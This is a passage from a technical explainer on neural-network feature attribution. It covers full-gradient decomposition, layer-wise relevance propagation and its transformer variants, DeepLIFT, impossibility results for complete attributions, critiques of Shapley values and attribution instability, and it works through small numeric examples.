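Srinivas and Fleuret account for the difference by treating each bias as one more input:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

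Here bₖ are the network's biases. The bias of −1 has a gradient of 1, so it contributes −1, and 2 − 1 = 1. This is the full-gradient decomposition, and it is exact for any ReLU network.

It also accounts for the 4 extra points in the running example. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals x1·x2, so a network can compute f as

x1 + 2·x2 + 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

At (1,1), the features receive 5 and 6 and the bias receives −4, for a total of 7. We use this network for the methods below because they depend on how a network computes its output.

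The sum is now right, but the reader has to interpret a −4 that belongs to no feature. In the example with redundant features, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the first constant receives 1 and everything else receives 0. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a one-feature version of this function and defend the result, because crediting the network's own parameters avoids choosing a baseline. That is an advantage, but someone who wants to know which feature raised the output from 0 to 1 learns only that a constant inside the network equals 1. The decomposition also sums to the output itself, so it matches the output difference only if the output at the baseline is zero.

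In practice the bias share can be large. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, subtracts a running average from each neuron's values, and this average acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth activation functions also add implicit biases. For example, a sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is 0, but input times gradient is zero there, so the whole 0.5 counts as bias.

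For image networks, FullGrad turns the decomposition into a picture. A convolutional filter adds its bias at every position in the image, so the bias terms form maps that can be laid over the map of the input terms. FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before adding the maps together, so the picture no longer sums to the output.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

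Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It starts with the output f(x), which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and passes this back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the features. The most basic way of dividing it up is the ε-rule. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes the following amount to its input i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

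Here zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus the neuron's bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU.

In the network for f at (1,1), the output neuron receives 1 from x1, 2 from x2 and 4 from the hidden neuron, so its relevance of 7 splits into 1, 2 and 4. Inside the hidden neuron, x1 and x2 contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, for a sum of 1. Each feature's contribution equals this sum, so each receives the hidden neuron's full relevance of 4, and the bias receives −4. The final relevances are 5 for x1, 6 for x2 and −4 for the bias.

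LRP's central principle is conservation, which requires every layer to have the same total relevance. Whether the ε-rule satisfies it depends on how biases are counted. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that Bach and colleagues count biases as additional neurons, so that no relevance is lost. The ε-rule is complete only under this convention, although Sarpong and Commey say that LRP is complete by construction. Most readers look at the features alone. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) state in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the relevances of the inputs add up to the output only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to test whether an LRP program works correctly.

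The stabiliser ε also absorbs a fraction ε/(|zⱼ| + ε) of the relevance passing through each neuron. This fraction is negligible when |zⱼ| is much larger than ε, but it is half when |zⱼ| equals ε.

There are several ways to avoid assigning relevance to the biases. One is to leave the bias out of the denominator. Each feature then receives half of the hidden neuron's 4 points, and the relevances become 3 and 4. Another is to divide the bias's −4 equally between the features, which also gives 3 and 4. These are the Shapley values, but only because the two features are interchangeable in the hidden neuron. For ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 1) at (1,1), the first way gives 2.25 and 0.75, while the second gives 2.5 and 0.5. Both pairs sum to the output of 3.

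*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes the first option, on the grounds that a bias contains no information about the particular input. According to Achtibat and colleagues, leaving out the bias can reverse the sign of the summed contributions, and therefore the sign of every relevance the neuron passes on. In *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021) take a third approach. They add other signals to the relevances, then subtract the same amount from every non-zero neuron to restore the original total. As with rescaling, the correct total is then no evidence that the attributions are correct.

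Other rules deal with noise. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −2, and no bias. The ε-rule gives them relevances of 3 and −2. When this happens in layer after layer, large positive and negative relevances build up and the attributions become noisy. The γ-rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's sum. For a positive sum it is

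Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ·Σ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the two inputs get 1.5 and −0.5. As γ grows, their relevances approach 1 and 0, which is the result of the z⁺-rule. The total is 1 in every case, so conservation cannot help the user choose γ.

### LRP as a modified gradient, and DeepLIFT

The ε-rule gave the same 5 and 6 as Input times Gradient because LRP with the ε-rule is equivalent to Input times Gradient for networks whose only activation function is ReLU. Ancona and colleagues prove this equivalence and credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar and to Kindermans and their co-authors.

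To see why, write φ for the activation function and suppose that the relevance of each neuron in some layer is its output φ(zⱼ) times a number Gⱼ. If ε is negligible, the ε-rule gives input i of that layer

Σⱼ (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · φ(zⱼ) · Gⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [φ(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · Gⱼ.

This is again the input's value times a number, so the same form holds at every layer down to the features. The number is what ordinary backpropagation would give if it used φ(z)/z in place of each activation function's slope, φ′(z). For ReLU, φ(z)/z and φ′(z) are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative.

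So on a ReLU network the ε-rule adds no information to Input times Gradient and has the same problem with saturation. It can be worse with other activation functions. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid function returns about 0.5, so φ(z)/z is about 50, although its slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule did not produce meaningful attributions for networks that used sigmoid or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

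DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, works backwards in a similar way but passes back the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline. It runs the network on both and, in its original "Rescale" version, replaces each slope with

(φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the neuron's value for the baseline. Biases cancel out of these differences. In the network for f, the value inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2. Feature x1 gets 1 + 4·(1/2) = 3 and x2 gets 2 + 4·(1/2) = 4. DeepLIFT also handles the redundant features, because the slope between baseline and input is not zero even though the gradient at the input is:

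| Method | f at (1,1), computed with ReLU: x1, x2 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1,1): x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Input times Gradient | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 5, 6 (biases −4) | 0, 0 (biases 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 3, 4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | 3, 4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Required total | 7 | 1 |

DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, but its attributions don't sum correctly when a network multiplies two of its own values together. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), whose output is 1 at (2,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). DeepLIFT uses a slope of 1/2 for the first ReLU, so x1 gets 2·(1/2)·1 = 1, and x2 also gets 1. The total is 2 instead of 1 because DeepLIFT has a rule for activation functions but uses the ordinary derivative for the product, which counts the product once for each factor. Integrated Gradients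 gives 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues encountered the problem in recurrent networks, which use multiplication to control how much information to keep from one step to the next.

### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use multiplication throughout. They split their input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. Each attention layer compares the tokens using vectors called queries and keys, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights, A, that sum to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values V. Its output is the product A·V, and both factors depend on the input.

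Applying the ε-rule to each factor in turn passes the full relevance to A and then again to V. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubles the total. The same thing happens if a program computes the interaction in f as a product. x1 and x2 each get 4 points for it, so the total is 11.

In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed treating A as a constant, so that all the relevance goes to V. This version, CP-LRP, conserves relevance at the product, but the queries and keys get none. The explanation therefore shows what each token contributed given the attention it received, but not why it received that attention. Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which gives half of the relevance to each factor. In a product of N factors, each gets 1/N of the relevance, which is also its Shapley value with a zero baseline. For the product in f, each factor gets 2 points, which makes the attributions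 3 and 4.

The half that goes to A must then pass back through softmax, and here AttnLRP gives up strict conservation. Even if all N scores are zero, softmax returns weights of 1/N, much as a neuron with a bias can return a positive number for an input of zero. AttnLRP treats this as a hidden bias and lets it absorb relevance. Its rule for score i is

Rᵢ(before) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σ Rⱼ),

where xᵢ is the score, sᵢ is the corresponding weight and the Rⱼ are the relevances of the weights. As Arras and colleagues point out, this is simply Input times Gradient for the softmax step.

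Several earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation at this step, either by passing relevance through unchanged or by distributing the bias's share equally. A score of zero could then receive relevance, which the next application of the ε-rule would divide by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried both approaches on the language model LLaMA 2-7b, with a question about a 1922 Everest expedition. The resulting explanations were useless, with relevances that reached about 10¹⁵ in size and looked like random noise, whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave values between −4 and 4.

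Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide a token's values by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged. Since f(kx) = f(x), differentiating with respect to k shows that Input times Gradient sums to 0 instead of f(x). According to Achtibat and colleagues, a linear approximation at the input leaves about 99 percent of the relevance in the bias term under common settings. CP-LRP and AttnLRP avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant, which lets relevance pass through unchanged.

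These rules mostly amount to treating some quantities as constants, so people can still compute them with ordinary gradients. Arras and colleagues prove that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP are equivalent to Input times Gradient on a slightly modified network. For example, to halve the relevance of a product a·b, the program computes it as ½·a·b + ½·a·b and excludes the second term from the gradient calculation, which halves the gradient without changing the output. On two models, this implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

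A program that misses one normalisation layer can lose most of the relevance without an error message. *HiLRP* (2026), a version for image transformers, holds the attention weights fixed. It therefore stops if it finds a normalisation layer without the special rule, and it records the total relevance at several stages of the network. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of for each type of layer. Their rules for 47 operations covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures. For an addition a + b, they suggest dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. With 3 and −2, this gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. This method conserves the total relevance and keeps the individual relevances small, but the reader can no longer see that the −2 lowered the result.

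### How the transformer versions perform

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing parts of the input with a baseline value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. A good attribution should make the model's output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so their score is the area between the two curves:

| Method | Image transformer (ViT-B-16), ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
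|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Integrated Gradients is complete apart from numerical error, but it does much worse than AttnLRP, which is not complete. On images, most of AttnLRP's advantage over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, since CP-LRP with the same rule scores almost as high. On text, where both methods used the ε-rule, the treatment of attention matters more.

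Arras and colleagues tested attributions on a task with a known answer, in which language models chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb and the attributions should point to the verb's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two most relevant tokens 88 percent of the time for AttnLRP and 69 percent for LRP with fixed attention weights. On the small version of GPT-2, the figures were 71 percent for AttnLRP, 74 percent for LRP with fixed weights, and 87 percent for ALTI-Logit, which decomposes the output in a different way. Input times Gradient reached 26 percent on GPT-2, slightly less than random numbers. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between model families with such similar components.

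*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that LRP was more faithful than every other method tested on models of gene activity. The comparison somewhat favours LRP, because the best combination of LRP rules for each model was chosen using the same test. In one model, replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with an alternative hardly changed the ranking of genes within the same cells (correlation 0.999).

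You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that AttnLRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 at (2,3,4) is 24. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, AttnLRP's equal split gives 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 gets the 12. Both sets of attributions sum to 24. They also trained a small attention network without softmax to recognise handwritten digits and computed its matrix products in two different orders. The outputs were identical, but AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly.

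You et al. then compared the methods with occlusion (leave-one-out) on the language model BERT. On short film reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with occlusion, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. They conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error. On longer reviews the two LRP versions were almost tied, at 0.26 and 0.25. These figures are only as informative as occlusion is reliable as a standard, which is doubtful for the longer reviews in particular. A long review may praise a film in five sentences, so removing any one word changes little, just as removing x1 or x2 alone changed nothing when either was enough.

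## What a correct sum tells you about the model

Attributions that sum to 7 at (1,1) account for the whole rise in f's output from (0,0). But people who ask for an explanation often want to know something else. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what she could change to get the loan, and a doctor may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image. Complete attributions can be a poor guide to both questions.

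### Contribution and sensitivity

Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish two senses in which a feature can be important. It can account for a large part of the output, which is what complete attributions measure, or a small change to it can change the output a lot. They prove that for piecewise linear models, a saliency map (a set of attributions, usually displayed as an image) cannot in general capture both.

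A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear rule, w·x + b, throughout each region. The weights w are the model's sensitivities to the features, so these are the same everywhere in a region. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore require the saliency map to depend only on the region's w and b, a condition they call weak dependence. Plain gradients satisfy this condition.

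If completeness means that the attributions sum to the output difference, then attributions that stay the same throughout a region cannot be complete when the output varies within it. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result by using a broader definition, under which a map is complete if some formula can recover f(x) from the map and x. One such formula multiplies each gradient by its input and adds up the results.

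Their proof is a counting argument. With D features, a linear rule has D weights and one constant, but the map has only D numbers, so two different rules must share a map. The formula would then have to return the same output for both rules at every input in the region, which is impossible because two different linear rules can't agree throughout a region. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the rule. Otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this. A baseline in another region doesn't generally help, because the output difference then depends on the constants of both regions.

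The gradients at the input and the baseline can miss a bias's effect on the output, as the ReLU version of f shows. Where x1 + x2 is greater than 1, this version equals 5·x1 + 6·x2 − 4. Changing the bias inside the ReLU from −1 to −0.5 raises the output at (1,1) from 7 to 9, but the output at (0,0) stays at zero and the weights in both regions stay the same. The gradients at the input and the baseline are therefore the same for both networks. This problem does not arise if the network has no biases or if the input and baseline lie in the same region. Full-gradients avoid it by giving the biases their own scores.

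Integrated Gradients is complete, so it has to violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with the following function and a baseline of (0,0):

- x1 + 3·x2 if both features are at most 1
- 3·x1 + x2 if both features are greater than 1
- 0 otherwise

A quarter of the straight line from the baseline to (4,4) falls under the first rule and the rest under the second, so x1 gets 4·(¼·1 + ¾·3) = 10 and x2 gets 4·(¼·3 + ¾·1) = 6. Two thirds of the line to (1.5,1.5) falls under the first rule, so x1 gets 2.5 and x2 gets 3.5. The ranking reverses, although the rule 3·x1 + x2 applies at both points and makes the output three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. At (2,2), the two features tie at 4 each.

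The effect doesn't depend on this function's jump to 0 when only one feature exceeds 1, which a ReLU network can't reproduce. It also occurs in the network 2·x2 + 3·ReLU(x1 − 1), which has weights of 3 on x1 and 2 on x2 wherever x1 is greater than 1. Its Integrated Gradients are (3, 4) at (2,2) and (9, 8) at (4,4). The Shapley values are the same because the features don't interact.

Such attributions correctly measure how much each input has added to the output so far, though Srinivas and Fleuret call them counter-intuitive. In the network above, x1 has no effect until it passes 1, so by (2,2) it has added only 3 of the 7 points, even though any further increase in x1 will matter more than the same increase in x2. Income tax works the same way. Someone who pays nothing on her first $20,000 and 40 percent on the rest owes $4,000 on an income of $30,000. Her average rate is about 13 percent,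 but to decide whether to work an extra hour, she needs the 40 percent rate she would owe on that hour's pay.

### Guessing how a model behaves

Attributions that violate weak dependence could still be useful if large attributions usually went with high sensitivity. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that nothing guarantees this. For sufficiently flexible models, any complete and linear method, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near an input.

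Completeness leaves almost no freedom in how a method attributes an additive model's output. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that when a model depends on a single feature, a complete method that gives zero to unused features must credit that feature with the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. If the method also satisfies linearity, the property from Shapley's axioms applied here to weighted sums of models, then each feature of an additive model gets its term's value at the input minus the term's value at the baseline, regardless of the term's values in between.

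This makes it easy to construct two models with equal attributions and opposite behaviour. Replace the first term of f with a function h:

f*(x1,x2) = h(x1) + 2·x2 + 4·x1·x2

As x1 goes from 0 to ½, h rises steadily from 0 to 5.5. It then falls at a rate of 9, reaching 1 at x1 = 1, and keeps falling. Because h(0) is 0 and h(1) is 1, f* has the same output as f at all four inputs where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. At (1,1), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 3 for x1 and 4 for x2, for either model. But a small increase in x1 from there raises f at a rate of 5 and lowers f* at the same rate.

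Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether increasing x1 would lower the output. She can use any rule she likes, including one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it answers "yes", taken over all the models for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it answers "no", taken over all the models for which "no" is correct. The attributions 3 and 4 could come from either f or f*, so the rule must answer "yes" with the same probability p in both cases. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the theorem's bound:

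specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that detects every kind of harmful increase at least 90 percent of the time therefore gives a false alarm at least 90 percent of the time for at least one model. Answering "yes" at random 90 percent of the time, without looking at the attributions, does just as well.

The same construction shows that you also can't tell from the attributions whether the output responds to a feature it ought to ignore, which is what people want to know when they look for spurious features. If h falls at a rate of 4 near x1 = 1, small changes to x1 at (1,1) have no effect on the output, but the attributions are still 3 and 4.

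The theorem holds only under two conditions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, or h would have no room to reverse direction. The class of possible models must also include both f and something like f*. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich. Neural networks easily qualify, but linear models don't. A linear model's attributions are wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so anyone who knows the input and the baseline can work out the weight of every feature that differs between them.

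The theorem describes a worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often attributions mislead in practice. Its bound depends on the least favourable models in the class, and training may rarely produce a function that rises to 5.5 and falls back to 1 between two ordinary inputs. Tessa Han and colleagues prove a related theorem about explanations that approximate a model near an input, and it has the same limitation.

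Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on tabular and image data. They examined whether attributions could identify changes to an input that would improve the model's output (recourse) and whether they could detect reliance on spurious features. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the share of true cases detected against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal line produced by random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which are not complete, sometimes did better on the tabular data.

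This suggests that the theorem matters in practice, but it doesn't show that completeness caused the poor results. Gradients measure sensitivity directly, so they should do well on questions about small changes.

The paper suggests choosing the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, one can run the model many times with different incomes near hers and look at the outputs. This brute-force approach takes little compute for a small network on tabular data but can take a lot for a large one. It also covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

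Attributions reveal more about sensitivity when the model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to unused features, its attributions for a smooth model equal

∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder,

where x₀ is any reference point and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The first part is Input times Gradient, measured from the baseline. The remainder is the method's attribution for whatever the linear approximation at x₀ leaves out. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, its size is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model. For f at (1,1), the gradients are 5 and 6 and the attributions are 3 and 4, so the remainder is −2 for each feature.

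In a linear model, M is 0 and all such methods agree exactly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard such agreement as a drawback, because known faults of Input times Gradient, such as its tendency to highlight edges in images, may carry over to the other methods. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of features. For an image of 10,000 pixels it is 5,000·L·M, so even slight curvature allows large differences between the methods.

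### Features that guarantee a prediction

Another question about a classifier is which features are enough to settle its answer. An abductive explanation is a smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction: as long as those features keep their values, the others can take any values without changing it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant if it belongs to none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a function of four binary features that does both at once:

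- If x3 is 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1.
- If x3 is 1 and x4 is 0, the output equals x1.
- If x3 is 1 and x4 is 1, the output equals x2.

At (0,0,1,1) the output is 0. The values x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 guarantee this, and so do x2 = 0 and x4 = 1. There are no other minimal sets, so x3 is irrelevant. The Shapley values below use all 16 possible inputs, equally likely, as the baseline:

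| Feature | Value | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | yes | −0.125 |
| x2 | 0 | yes | −0.333 |
| x3 | 1 | no | 0.083 |
| x4 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.375 |

The function returns 1 for 6 of the 16 inputs, so its average output is 0.375 and the total is exactly right.

Feature x3 gets credit because learning that it is 1 raises the average output from 0.375 to 0.5. Feature x4 gets none because its contributions cancel. If only x1 is known, learning that x4 is 1 raises the average output from 0.125 to 0.25, and if only x2 is known, the same information lowers it from 0.125 to 0. The other contributions are zero or cancel in the same way.

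An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions returns 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1,1,1,1) it returns 0, and the first three features guarantee this output regardless of x4. Yet x4 has a Shapley value of 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Huang and Marques-Silva warn that a reader may take the positive value to mean that x4 could help change the prediction, although no minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction includes x4.

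They prove that such functions exist for any number of features. To give a relevant feature a value of zero, for example, they take two copies of any function, each with its own features, and add a selector that decides which copy to use. If both copies have the same input values, the selector's contributions cancel, so its value is zero. The proof gives little information about how common these functions are. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four features, they guarantee only that at least two have both faults. They describe these lower bounds as loose and leave the actual distribution to future work.

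*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds initial experiments on publicly available classifiers, where Shapley values were also misleading about which features mattered more. Its early tests suggest that fixed baselines make the problem worse. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, makes the argument more briefly and concludes that it challenges many proposed uses of feature importance in high-stakes decisions.

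Whether these results refute Shapley values depends on what an attribution should mean. Huang and Marques-Silva quote the principle that a feature with no influence on the prediction should get zero. The dummy axiom covers only features that never change the value function, and x3 does change it. If x1 is 0 and x2 and x4 are 1, switching x3 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. So x3 influences the function, but not whether the output at (0,0,1,1) is guaranteed. The Shapley values correctly describe changes in the average output. They mislead only readers who take them to show which features guarantee the prediction, though many will read them that way.

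*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models with numerical outputs, including ones whose output can change only at a limited rate. It treats two outputs as the same if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. This extension addresses another possible objection, that a classifier's outputs are labels and averaging labels makes no sense.

A more constructive response keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which mainly concerns database queries, proposes measures derived from the Shapley value as candidates for fixing these faults. Suppose v is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, x2 then gets 2/3, x1 and x4 get 1/6 each, and x3, the only irrelevant feature, gets 0. These attributions are also complete, but they sum to the change in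 v, which is 1, rather than to the change in the model's output.

### Correlated features and retraining

Complete attributions can also differ widely between models that make the same predictions. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The functions 7·x1, 7·x2 and f fit the data equally well. Their attributions at (1,1) are (7, 0), (0, 7) and (3, 4), and each set is complete and correct for its own model. The attributions a lender reports could therefore depend on the random numbers it used in training.

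Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that this is unavoidable. They prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of features by overall importance, such as average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, can be at once faithful, stable and complete. Here "complete" means only that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that attributions have the right sum.

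The proof starts with two features that are interchangeable in the data. For any such pair, there are two equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders. A ranking that places one feature above the other therefore can't be both faithful, which requires matching each model's order, and stable, which requires staying the same for both models.

Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model with two highly correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. They say that either could come out as the main driver in about half of 20 retraining runs. A rejected applicant could then get a different reason even though neither her application nor the data had changed. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed unstable feature rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which they say brings the rate of reversals below 1 percent and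 leaves interchangeable features tied.

The preprint's computer-checked proof guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Some of the preprint's numerical results assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it, which is at best approximately true. The averages describe the group of models and may not describe the single model that made a given decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods with both completeness and linearity can fail to reveal a model's behaviour. The preprint misreports this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

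*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, provides independent evidence of instability. It compared attributions between models that differed only in their random seed and found an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on just a few parts of the signal. The study links this to implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with equal outputs for every input must get equal attributions. But the study's networks only had similarly high accuracy, so the axiom does not require their attributions to match. The networks may have used different parts of the signal, so their different attributions may have been correct.

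Unstable attributions can therefore still describe the model correctly. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The mistake is to treat one model's attributions as facts about the data, such as which part of a heartbeat indicates disease.

That inference can fail even with a single, perfectly accurate model. Suppose one sensor records a patient's fever plus the warmth of the room, and another records only the warmth of the room. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the fever exactly. If the readings are 5 and 3 above normal, their attributions relative to normal readings are 5 and −3, which correctly sum to a fever of 2. The second reading gets −3 even though the warmth of the room has nothing to do with the patient's illness. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists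 Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LRP and LIME among the methods that give importance to suppressors. The −3 is still correct as a description of what the model does, because the model uses the second sensor.

### Whether to require completeness

The best argument for completeness is that some people want to divide up an output. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* notes that Sundararajan and colleagues think of attribution as assigning blame or credit for the output to the features. This is like splitting a restaurant bill, where the shares should add up to the total. From this point of view, f and f* pose no problem for completeness. Both outputs rose from 0 to 7, and what would happen if x1 rose further doesn't affect how to divide the 7.

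Completeness also makes it possible to combine the attributions of several features. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks during surgery. The model extracts many features from each signal, and the study sums their attributions to get a total for that signal. These totals still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a property that averaging the attributions would lose. The paper also cites completeness as a way to keep attributions on roughly the same scale as the output. Completeness alone does this for the total, but it doesn't limit the size of individual attributions.

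Dropping completeness also means that Shapley's remaining axioms no longer determine a single method, since the Banzhaf value satisfies them too. A user would need some other reason to prefer one method's numbers over another's.

The argument against completeness is that few people who read attributions need to divide a prediction among its features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations, and that fixing their mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. A loan applicant who wants to reapply needs to know how changes to her application would affect the model's output. Attributions that sum correctly can tell her less about this than a few trial runs of the model would.

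Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that completeness is too restrictive when combined with the rule that unused features get zero, because together the two fix the attributions of every one-feature model, regardless of their purpose. They also show that completeness leads to a contradiction if it doesn't refer to a baseline. For example, a model that always returns 5 uses no features, so every attribution must be 0, but completeness would require the attributions to sum to 5.

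Their alternative keeps only linearity. They approximate the model with many small boxes, each with a constant output, choose a simple attribution for a single box, and add up the results. One natural choice assigns each feature the model's average output when that feature is fixed at its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For f at (1,1), this gives 4 for x1 and 4.5 for x2. Each number can be interpreted without deciding how to divide the interaction between the features, but their sum, 8.5, has no meaning. Subtracting the overall average of 2.5 from each gives 1.5 and 2, which add up to 3.5. The output at (1,1) is 4.5 above average, and the difference of 1 is the part of the interaction that appears only when both features are known.

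## How a network is distilled into a decision tree

A rejected loan applicant can follow the path for a higher income through the lender's surrogate tree and read off a new estimate. The way the lender trained the tree determines how closely this estimate matches that of the lender's own model.

### Growing a tree from a teacher's outputs

Ordinary distillation into a tree has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
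2. Run the teacher on each one and use its outputs as labels.
3. Grow the tree from a single leaf. At each leaf, try every feature and threshold, and keep the split that makes the labels on each side most alike.
4. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit or when further splits barely help. Alternatively, grow a large tree and then prune the least useful splits.

Each leaf returns the mean label of the inputs that reach it or, if the teacher is a classifier, their most common class.

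Let f be the teacher, and let the training set be the four binary inputs. A tree with no splits returns the mean output, 2.5, for every input, and its mean squared error is 7.25. A split on x1 separates the outputs 0 and 2 from 1 and 7 and reduces the error to 5. A split on x2 separates 0 and 1 from 2 and 7 and reduces the error to 3.25, so the algorithm splits on x2. The two leaves return 0.5 and 4.5, so the residual at (1,1) is 2.5.

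| Tree | Leaves | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 7.25 | 0 |
| Split on x2 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.55 |
| Split on x2, then on x1 where x2 is 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.98 |
| Split on x2, then on x1 on both sides | 4 | 0 | 1 |
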